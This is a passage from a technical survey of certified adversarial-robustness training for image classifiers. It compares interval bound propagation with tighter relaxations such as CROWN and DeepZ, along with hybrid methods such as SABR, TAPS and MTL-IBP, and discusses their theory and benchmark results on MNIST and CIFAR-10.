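At radius 0.3, certified accuracy falls almost steadily as the bounds get tighter. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows a similar pattern, with 29.0% for IBP and at most 24.3% for the others, excluding CROWN, which ran out of memory. But at radius 0.1, the five methods are close together, with DeepZ slightly ahead of IBP, and in a fully connected network DeepZ leads by three points. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii.

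Chance does not explain the gap at radius 0.3. Ten IBP runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, although the other relaxations took too much compute to repeat.

The verifier matters more. DeepZ trails IBP by 17 points in certified accuracy but by only 2.7 points in accuracy under attack, so a complete verifier might remove much of the gap. The paper's cross-checks support this. The DeepZ and CROWN columns in the cross-check table appear to be swapped, because the values for networks trained and certified with the same method don't match the main results. After correcting for this, CROWN certifies 74.0% of the images for the DeepZ-trained network, which is four points more than DeepZ does and also more than the 70.2% for the CROWN-trained network.

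The clearest evidence that the problem lies in optimisation comes from comparing hBox with IBP. For any fixed weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best possible network under hBox is at least as good as the best under IBP. Training with hBox still ended three points lower. Unless overfitting explains the difference, gradient descent must have missed better weights.

### A bound that jumps

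CROWN uses the same lines as CROWN-IBP, so the lower line has slope 1 if the neuron's input interval reaches further above zero than below, and slope 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can switch the slope, which makes the final bound jump.

Take a network with one neuron and one adjustable weight $w$:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The neuron's input lies in $[w-1,\, w+1]$. If $w$ is zero or slightly negative, the slope is 0 and CROWN's lower bound on $y$ is 1. If $w$ is slightly positive, the slope is 1 and the bound is $(w - 1) + 1 = w$. As $w$ passes zero from below, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1, which IBP computes exactly on both sides of zero.

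Suppose the training objective is to raise this lower bound, and $w$ is currently 0.1. The bound is 0.1 and its gradient is +1, so gradient descent on the loss increases $w$. A small step in the opposite direction would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient contains no information about the bound's values beyond the jump.

hBox's bounds jump where a neuron stops being unstable, because hBox then replaces the neuron's interval with an exact formula. For example, the difference of two identical neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, is always zero, but hBox's lower bound for it falls towards −2 as $w$ approaches 1 from below, then jumps to 0 at $w = 1$. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ never jump.

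They also tested the effect of jumps directly, by deliberately spoiling IBP. One variant widens every interval by a fixed amount $\omega$ at both ends before each ReLU. The other variants widen it by an amount that varies between zero and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern, with a chosen number of jumps per unit. These variants are tighter than the continuous one, since they never add more than $\omega$. The table gives mean certified accuracy over four seeds, on MNIST at radius 0.3:

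| Widening ω | No jumps | 1 jump per unit | 100 jumps per unit | 1,000 jumps per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps do no harm, and the tighter bounds help a little. With many large jumps, the trained network is no more accurate than one that always gives the same answer. This is good evidence that discontinuity can ruin training with a tighter bound, but it does not show that CROWN's own jumps are frequent or large enough to do so.

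### Bounds that bend

Discontinuities cannot explain why DeepZ performs badly, since its bounds are continuous. Jovanović and colleagues therefore add a second property, sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and derive how the final bounds depend on $\delta$. For IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$.

For DeepZ and CROWN, the line above an unstable ReLU has slope $u/(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the input interval and both change with $\delta$. The bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the degree can reach 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, but only 20,100 for CROWN-IBP because its inner intervals come from IBP. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are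 worst-case limits, and a polynomial of high degree can still be almost straight.

The two properties distinguish IBP from the other relaxations, but they don't predict how the others rank. CROWN does badly on both properties and DeepZ on only one, yet they perform about equally well. CROWN-IBP with beta at 1 also does badly on both, but it beats DeepZ by more than five points at radius 0.3. The same faults are present at radius 0.1 but do little harm there. Jovanović and colleagues searched systematically for modified relaxations without these faults, but improving one property usually worsened another, and no variant beat IBP.

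Sungyoon Lee and colleagues gave a related explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021). They emphasise the smoothness of the loss, which they define by how much it varies along the path that training takes. Both groups conclude that tight relaxations create harder optimisation problems and that IBP succeeds because its loss is well behaved. However, the theory of Lee and colleagues assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox all violate this assumption, because their losses can jump when the weights change by an arbitrarily small amount.

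### Smoothing the loss

If a rough loss causes the paradox, then smoothing the loss should let tight relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, carried out this test. They replaced the loss at the current weights $\theta$ by its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big]$$

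They prove that the average is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast. If the weights are bounded, the average is also Lipschitz continuous.

In the one-neuron example with $w = 0.1$, the original gradient is +1, so gradient descent moves $w$ away from the better side of the jump. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, the average includes many points on the better side. The gradient of the smoothed bound is then about −1.6, so gradient descent moves $w$ toward that side.

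The average is too expensive to compute exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two approximations. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of weights on opposite sides of $\theta$. It then adds up the random directions, weighted by the difference in loss:

$$\hat g \;\propto\; \sum_i \xi_i\,\big[L(\theta+\xi_i) - L(\theta-\xi_i)\big]$$

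PGPE doesn't need the relaxation's gradient, so it also works with bounds that aren't differentiable. But it usually runs 256 evaluations per step, which lets it try only 128 directions, and even a tiny network has thousands of weights.

Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at randomly shifted weights, and two samples per step were enough. This average does not include the effect of the jumps, so in the one-neuron example it is +0.84, which still has the wrong sign. Any benefit from RGS therefore probably comes from smoothing out bends and small local optima, not from repairing jumps.

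The amount of smoothing also matters. When Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a small network, smoothing with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$ changed little, $5\cdot10^{-5}$ removed a bad local minimum, and $5\cdot10^{-4}$ left the curve almost flat. Yet they trained with an even larger initial value, $10^{-3}$, and PGPE worked best between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the plots are apparently of little use for choosing a training value.

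### How far tight relaxations catch up

Balauca and colleagues certified all networks with the same complete verifier, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison. They call the tight relaxation DeepPoly, but it is mathematically identical to CROWN. The PGPE experiments used a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and gave these certified accuracies:

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | IBP with PGPE | CROWN with PGPE |
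|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

The first two columns show that the paradox persists under a complete verifier, though at the small radii the gap is only about one point. With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, but part of that reversal occurs because PGPE lowers IBP's own accuracy by three to four points. At the large radii, CROWN with PGPE leads IBP with PGPE by at most 0.4 points, and ordinary IBP training beats both.

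The comparison is also harder to interpret because PGPE started from a network already trained on PGD attacks, while the ordinary runs started from random weights. In a separate MNIST experiment with CROWN, the PGD-trained starting network had a certified accuracy of 94.02%, and PGPE with 256 evaluations raised it to only 94.19%. For networks this small, a complete verifier can evidently certify high accuracy without certified training. The paper does not report the accuracy of the starting networks in the main comparison, which is needed as a baseline.

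RGS is the cleaner test because its runs used the same starting weights and schedules as ordinary training. On the tiny MNIST network at radius 0.1, it raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% and lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%. Random changes to the weights therefore don't help every method, and they help the tight relaxation most.

RGS is also cheap enough for a five-layer network, with 281,000 weights on CIFAR-10. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of MTL-IBP:

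| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 96.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 53.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | not given | 19.73% | 18.07% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | not given | 87.04% | 88.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | not given | 25.25% | 29.62% |

At the small radii, CROWN with smoothing is the best method in every row. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN beats IBP by almost eight points even without smoothing, and smoothing adds less than two. The looser IBP bounds therefore don't train a better network in this setting when a strong verifier checks both.

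At large radii, the tight CROWN relaxation still trains worse networks than IBP, even with smoothing. Balauca and colleagues suspect that networks need stronger regularisation there than CROWN provides, because otherwise too many neurons stay unstable for a verifier to succeed. This does not fit their CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 very well, because the CROWN network was less robust, not merely harder to certify. Its adversarial accuracy was 25.93%, less than a percentage point above its certified accuracy, so the verifier certified almost every input that withstood the attack. The IBP network reached 29.14% under the same attack.

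Training with CROWN and RGS worked better when it started from IBP-trained weights. It reached 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3 and 29.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the original IBP networks. Good weights for the tight relaxation therefore exist near those IBP finds, which again suggests that the difficulty is reaching them. CROWN-IBP trains in the opposite order, with the tight bounds first.

Training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with CROWN and RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours, calculated from the published time per epoch, compared with one hour for IBP and about three for MTL-IBP on the same type of card. Most of this comes from CROWN, since RGS only doubles the computation. PGPE takes about 840 GPU-hours even for the tiny CIFAR-10 network. Balauca and colleagues considered CNN7 too large to train with these methods. A wider five-layer network trained with RGS reached 59.34% at 2/255,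 five points below the CNN7 that CTBENCH trained with MTL-IBP. It is unknown whether smoothing would still help on a network the size of CNN7.

### How training makes loose bounds tight

Looser bounds often train better networks partly because of the shape of the loss and partly because networks adapt to interval bounds during training. Mao and colleagues track this adaptation through tightness, the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius.

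The same-sign condition for exact bounds limits what a network can compute. For example, if two linear layers meet it and have no zero weights, they cannot have one output that rises with two inputs and another that rises with the first but falls with the second. IBP training pushes networks towards meeting this condition, which regularises them strongly and lowers their natural accuracy.

For two linear layers with random weights and $d$ neurons between them, the ratio of the expected radii is

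$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A network four times as wide therefore starts out half as tight. Depth is worse, because tightness shrinks by at least a factor of $\tau(d)$ for every two layers. With 500 neurons per layer, six layers have a tightness of at most 0.0002. In two-layer ReLU networks, tightness is higher by a factor of about 1.4, because half of the neurons are off and cannot add to the error.

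Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training raises tightness in linear networks, under fairly restrictive conditions. Tightness must be the same for every input-output pair, and the true radii must be less sensitive to the weights than the IBP radii. Then a small gradient step that lowers the extra loss caused by the box cannot reduce tightness. They formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

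Wide layers seem harmful at the start of training but are useful later. Suppose images vary in only 100 independent directions within a pixel space of very high dimension. A linear layer with 100 neurons can store every image without loss, and the next layer can restore it, but the boxes become larger. If the directions are random, exact propagation enlarges the radius about 8-fold and IBP about 64-fold. A layer as wide as the image avoids this because it can copy the pixels.

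The experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, and the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers. Making CNN7 up to 16 times wider kept raising that share, with diminishing returns. The gains on test images were small. At 2/255, doubling CNN7's width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18%. Mao and colleagues claim an improvement in all settings, but in their table IBP's certified accuracy falls from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

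### When tightness is worth its price

In a comparison of four methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the best tightness depended on the radius. COLT (2020) uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR applies them to a small part of the box.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
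| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

The two methods with very low tightness certify the most images at 2/255 but the fewest at 8/255. Mao and colleagues copied the accuracies of COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers, so differences between verifiers may explain part of this, but the reversal is large. Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii. At 2/255, it drops from 78.4% for COLT to 63.0% for IBP.

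In 2025, CTBENCH examined the same relationship using one code base for all methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that lower tightness goes with better certified accuracy at small radii, but they found no clear relationship at large ones. This confirms the pattern for small radii but weakens it for large ones. High tightness may help at 8/255 without explaining why one method beats another there, especially since SABR and IBP are so close in the table.

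Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, so their scores do not apply to networks that have adapted to IBP. At a small perturbation radius, a complete verifier can certify a network that has not adapted, so restricting the weights to suit IBP mostly reduces accuracy. At a large radius, the restriction seems to be worth the lost accuracy, although nobody has shown exactly why.

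### What interval arithmetic can certify in principle

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that networks suited to interval bounds exist. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network for which IBP gives nearly exact bounds on the function. On every box in the set, the ends of the output interval are within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum.

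In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Zi Wang and colleagues extended this result to a broad class of activation functions they call squashable, and showed that two hidden layers are enough. These theorems prove that such networks exist, but don't show that gradient descent can find them. Wang and colleagues also proved that turning an arbitrary network into one that IBP can analyse precisely is NP-hard.

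The impossibility theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* seems to contradict this. Mirman, Baader and Vechev take three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. They prove that no feed-forward ReLU network of any size can classify these points and have IBP certify all three at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbours.

The proof starts from a network that is correct at every radius below 1. Such a network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output is zero at both class boundaries, −1 and 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, IBP's bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. IBP's bounds for some interval inside $(-1, 1)$ therefore include zero, so the certificate fails at some radius below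 1.

The theorems are compatible because the existence theorem allows a different network for each radius. For any radius below 1, even 0.999, there is a network that IBP can certify at all three points, but no single network works for every such radius. Certified training normally uses one fixed radius, so the three-point theorem does not rule out perfect certified accuracy in practice.

A stronger result in the same paper holds even at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For a radius $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, IBP cannot certify $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of these points for any such ReLU network. This rules out certifying 9 or more points at radius 0.5, and 25 or more at radius 0.1. A network with one hidden layer can always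 classify such points robustly, so the obstacle is interval arithmetic, not the network's capacity.

The existence theorem covers deep networks at a fixed radius, provided that the boxes of different classes do not touch. Mirman, Baader and Vechev present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and natural accuracy, but given this theorem, that goes too far for networks such as CNN7, which have several hidden layers and are trained for one radius. For these networks, the known difficulties are finding suitable weights and classifying new images well under the restrictions that interval bounds impose.

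## 2020 to 2024: training on estimates that are not guaranteed bounds

A certificate does not depend on the training loss, so a network can be trained on any loss, even one that underestimates the true worst-case loss. Most of the leading methods from 2020 to 2024 train on estimates of the worst-case loss that are not guaranteed bounds, then use a strong verifier to certify the trained network.

Researchers trained on estimates that are not guaranteed bounds because IBP training reduces natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP network of Shi and colleagues classified only 66.84% of unperturbed images correctly. PGD-trained networks are more accurate but nearly impossible to verify. Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of the neurons in a PGD-trained network were unstable at 2/255, compared with 1.2% in an IBP-trained one. An estimate between the PGD loss and the IBP loss offers a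 compromise without requiring tighter guaranteed bounds, which are hard to train on.

Papers often call these methods "unsound", but the word applies only to the training loss, since the final verifier is as sound as before. IBP training produces a usable certificate with very little extra computation, whereas these networks need hours or days of verification before anyone knows their certified accuracy.

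### Attacks inside the network

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) describes training as a contest between a verifier and an adversary. The verifier computes a region containing everything the network can compute for a box of images, and the adversary searches that region for a point that would make the proof fail. The paper's method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), proceeds one layer at a time.

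The first stage is PGD training on images, with some extra penalties. In stage $j$, COLT freezes the first $j$ layers and computes a zonotope $Z_j(x)$ that encloses their possible outputs. PGD then searches the zonotope, and the remaining layers $f^j$ train on the point it finds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, write out the loss, here with slightly different symbols:

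$$L_{\text{COLT}} = t\Big[\max_{z \in Z_j(x)} L(f^j(z), y) + \rho_j \sum_i \max(0,-l_i)\max(0,u_i)\Big] + (1-t)\max_{z \in Z_{j-1}(x)} L(f^{j-1}(z), y) + \gamma\lVert\theta^j\rVert_1$$

The weight $t$ rises from 0 to 1 early in the stage, moving training gradually from the previous stage's loss to the new one. The sum penalises unstable neurons in the next layer, with $l_i$ and $u_i$ as the ends of neuron $i$'s input interval. The last term keeps the weights small. Balunović and Vechev chose the main settings, $\rho_j$ and the training radius, separately for each stage.

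This loss can be too high, because the zonotope contains points that no image maps to, or too low, because PGD can miss the worst point.

At 2/255, Balunović and Vechev reported 78.4% natural and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best competing result. (Their research group's website lists 78.8% and 58.1%, presumably from an earlier version.) At 8/255, COLT reached 51.7% natural and 27.5% certified accuracy, compared with 33.06% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP. The certificates came from an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, and certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to the page with Balunović and Vechev's code. Training the 2/255 network with the original program took about 48 hours on De Palma and colleagues' hardware.

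### A larger box for the attack

De Palma and colleagues wanted COLT's accuracy without its stages. Their method, IBP-R, trains all layers together:

$$L_{\text{IBP-R}} = t\Big[\max_{x' \in B_{a\epsilon}(x)} L(f(x'), y) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \max(0,-l_i)\max(0,u_i)\Big] + (1-t)\,L(f(x), y) + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

PGD attacks a box whose radius is $a$ times the target radius, with $a$ at least 1.6. For a target radius of 2/255, the attack radius is 4.2/255. A network that withstands these attacks should have extra margin inside the target box, so a verifier can succeed with looser bounds.

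The sum now runs over all layers, and the intervals come from plain IBP. For an unstable neuron, half the product is the area of the triangle that encloses the ReLU in the usual linear relaxation. An interval from −1 to 3 gives an area of 1.5. If training shifts the interval to −0.1 and 3.9, the area falls to 0.195, and it is zero once the neuron is stable. The weight $\rho$ controls how strongly training pushes neurons towards stability.

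De Palma and colleagues designed IBP-R for the branch-and-bound verifiers that had improved greatly by the 2021 verifier competition. They used one called OVAL, with bounds from a method named β-CROWN and a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. They also retrained the main rival, which was unusual. They rewrote COLT in their own software, trained both methods three times and used the same verifier for all the networks:

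| Radius | Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% ± 0.24 | 61.88% ± 0.11 | 8.5 h |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% ± 0.52 | 61.97% ± 0.18 | 2.6 h |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% ± 0.14 | 28.73% ± 0.23 | 2.9 h |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% ± 0.21 | 27.87% ± 0.01 | 1.6 h |

IBP-R's certified accuracy at 2/255 is about 1.5 points higher than COLT's published 60.5%, but only 0.09 points higher than the retrained COLT's, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either method. Its advantage over COLT is speed. Part of COLT's improvement over its published result comes from the verifier, since Müller and colleagues later certified 61.02% with the released COLT network and a newer verifier. The remaining 0.9 points probably come from the new training runs.

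### A small box around the attack

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), the method of Müller and colleagues, was the first of this group to do well at both radii. It runs an eight-step PGD attack and then applies IBP to a small box near the point that the attack finds. The small box has radius $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If it sticks out of the original box, SABR moves its centre $x'$ inwards until it fits. The loss is the usual certified loss for the small box:

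$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i(x',\,\lambda\epsilon)}\Big)$$

Here $\underline{m}_i(x', \lambda\epsilon)$ is IBP's lower bound on margin $i$ in the small box. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is IBP, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes PGD training.

Müller and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255. Suppose the attack raises a pixel with the value 100 as far as it can. At 2/255 the pixel may range from 98 to 102, and the small box covers only 101.6 to 102. At 8/255 the range is 92 to 108, and the small box covers 96.8 to 108. The small box at 2/255 has a tenth of the full box's side length, which in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions gives it $10^{-3072}$ of the volume, so the loss takes almost none of the allowed images into account.

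Shrinking the box narrows the final bounds more than proportionally, because most neurons in certified networks are inactive. For example, if a neuron's input interval is centred at −1, the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.5 when the radius is 1.5, and between 0 and 2 when the radius is 3, so doubling the input radius quadruples the output range. When the radius is below 1, the output is always zero. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones.

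The position of the small box is crucial. On the first 1,000 test images at 2/255, with $\lambda = 0.05$, Müller and colleagues compared several choices:

| Small box | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Near the PGD point (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Near the point from a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| At a random position | 84.1% | 28.3% |
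| Around the PGD point, allowed to stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |

For the published 2/255 network, SABR also shrinks the outputs of unstable neurons. If such a neuron can output anything from 0 to $u$, training continues with the interval from 0 to $0.8u$. The resulting intervals are no longer guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, even for inputs in the small box. According to the appendix, the factor is 0.8 and no other network in the main results uses it.

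### Bounds first, attack second

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* that COLT trains the later layers to tolerate the enclosures but does not train the frozen layers to keep them small. Their method, TAPS, also attacks points inside the network but trains all layers at once.

TAPS splits the network into a first part and a second part $g$. IBP computes a box $[\underline{z}, \overline{z}]$ for the outputs of the first part. PGD then searches this box once for each rival class, looking for the point where the correct class has the smallest lead:

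$$\hat{m}_i = \min_{z \in [\underline{z},\, \overline{z}]} \big(g(z)_y - g(z)_i\big), \qquad L_{\text{TAPS}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\hat{m}_i}\Big)$$

PGD finds the minimum only approximately. IBP's overestimate in the first part and PGD's underestimate in the second therefore partly cancel.

Training the first part requires a gradient that connects the attacked point to the ends of the box. None exists naturally, so Mao and colleagues define one by hand. If the attacked point is in the lower half of a neuron's interval, the gradient goes to the lower end, and its strength falls linearly from 1 at that end to 0 at the middle. For an interval from 0 to 1 and an attacked point at 0.1, the strength is 0.8 for the lower end and 0 for the upper end.

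The most important setting is where the network is split. The published CIFAR-10 networks have five ReLU layers in the attacked part for perturbations of 2/255 and one for 8/255. TAPS reduces to IBP when the attacked part has no ReLU layers.

Networks trained with TAPS alone are hard to verify. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues certified only 17.5% of the images they tested on such a network, although 94.5% withstood attacks. They therefore multiplied the two losses, $L_{\text{TAPS}} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}$, and gave the TAPS gradient five times the weight of the IBP gradient. This raised certified accuracy to 93.62% and cut the average verification time from 817 to 6.9 seconds per image.

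STAPS replaces IBP with SABR in both factors, so the box for the first part starts from a small region around an attacked image. Its two main settings are the split and SABR's $\lambda$. At 2/255, the replacement raised natural accuracy from 75.09% to 79.76% and certified accuracy from 61.56% to 62.98%. At 8/255, it raised natural accuracy from 49.76% to 52.82% but lowered certified accuracy from 35.10% to 34.65%.

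### Mixing the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that much of this machinery is unnecessary. They call a family of losses expressive if a single weight $\alpha$ moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at $\alpha = 0$ to the certified loss at $\alpha = 1$. SABR qualifies, with $\lambda$ as the weight. Their own three examples are simpler:

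$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

$$L_{\text{CC-IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\,m_i^{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\underline{m}_i]}\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha} \cdot L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

MTL-IBP averages the losses, CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $m_i^{\text{adv}}$ are the loss and the margins at the attacked image, and $\underline{m}_i$ are the IBP bounds for the whole box.

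Suppose an attack on some image finds a loss of 0.5 and IBP gives 8. With only two classes, the three objectives are:

| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 3.81 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

If the true worst-case loss is 0.8, the MTL-IBP loss matches it at $\alpha = 0.04$, underestimates it at smaller weights and overestimates it at larger ones. The weight also determines how much a reduction in each loss improves the objective. At $\alpha = 0.004$, lowering the attack loss by 0.1 improves the objective about 25 times as much as lowering the IBP loss by 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the same reduction in attack loss improves it only a tenth as much as lowering the IBP loss by 1.

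For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues used weights of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The corresponding weights were 0.01 and 0.5 for CC-IBP, and 0.095 and 0.5 for Exp-IBP. At 2/255 they also used IBP-R's larger attack radius of 4.2/255, but computed the IBP bounds only over the target box. The attacked image can then lie outside that box, so the attack loss is no longer guaranteed to be smaller than the IBP loss.

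*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) had already combined an attack loss with a bound-based loss, and its baseline used the MTL-IBP formula with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. At 8/255 that baseline had an IBP-certified accuracy of 26.22%, whereas MTL-IBP with the same weight reached about 34.6%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference of about eight points to the older layer-by-layer training procedure and to their own use of the initialisation and penalties from Shi and colleagues.

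The attack matters more at the smaller radius. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image in MTL-IBP with the unperturbed one and raised $\alpha$ to compensate, certified accuracy fell from 63.24% to 36.09% at 2/255, but only from 35.44% to 33.62% at 8/255. Without the attack, the loss is essentially the 2018 loss with a constant kappa, so the result at 8/255 is relevant to the disputed 2018 record, whose undisclosed PGD loss supposedly lowered the verified error by five points. In MTL-IBP, the attack improved certified accuracy at that radius by 1.8 points, although the two recipes differ too much for a firm comparison.

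### Does a closer estimate train a better network?

Müller et al. (SABR) and Mao et al. (TAPS) attribute their gains to more precise estimates of the true worst-case loss, which regularise the network less. On a small MNIST network, where an exact solver can compute the true value, SABR's mean error was one-sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was one-fifth of SABR's.

De Palma and colleagues tested the explanation on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of the weight $\alpha$ at each of the two radii, and measured how far each training loss was from a worst-case loss computed by branch and bound on 100 held-out images. For each method and radius, they picked the network with the lowest sum of ordinary and worst-case loss. In five of the six cases, a different network had the training loss closest to the worst-case loss. For CC-IBP at 2/255, $\alpha = 0.003$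 gave the closest training loss and $\alpha = 0.01$ gave the lowest sum. After training on the full training set, $\alpha = 0.003$ gave 81.93% natural and 61.12% certified accuracy, and $\alpha = 0.01$ gave 79.95% and 63.70%.

This is good evidence that precision is not the whole explanation. Precision may still be useful, because the closer estimate gave higher natural accuracy. The finding that the selected networks at 2/255 had trained on overestimates is fairly reliable, since the branch-and-bound value is itself an upper bound on the true loss.

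### Large gains at 2/255, small ones at 8/255

The table lists the CIFAR-10 accuracies as originally published, with natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The time column gives either the time limit per image or the total time for the test set.

| Method | Verifier | Time | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | IBP | negligible | 66.84%, 52.85% | 48.94%, 34.97% |
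| COLT | mixed-integer solver | up to several days in total | 78.4%, 60.5% | 51.7%, 27.5% |
| IBP-R | OVAL | 1,800 s per image | 78.19%, 61.97% | 51.43%, 27.87% |
| SABR | MN-BaB | about 28 h in total | 79.24%, 62.84% | 52.38%, 35.13% |
| TAPS | MN-BaB | 46 h and 7 h in total | 75.09%, 61.56% | 49.76%, 35.10% |
| STAPS | MN-BaB | 111 h and 22 h in total | 79.76%, 62.98% | 52.82%, 34.65% |
| CC-IBP | OVAL | 1,800 s per image | 80.09%, 63.78% | 53.71%, 35.27% |
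| MTL-IBP | OVAL | 1,800 s per image | 80.11%, 63.24% | 53.35%, 35.44% |
| Exp-IBP | OVAL | 1,800 s per image | 80.61%, 61.65% | 53.97%, 35.04% |

MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier whose relaxations cover several neurons jointly. For TAPS and STAPS, Mao and colleagues also used it to search for adversarial examples for up to 1,000 seconds.

The best certified accuracy is 10.9 points above IBP's at radius 2/255 and 0.47 points above it at 8/255. Natural accuracy improved by about 13 points at 2/255 and by four to five points at 8/255.

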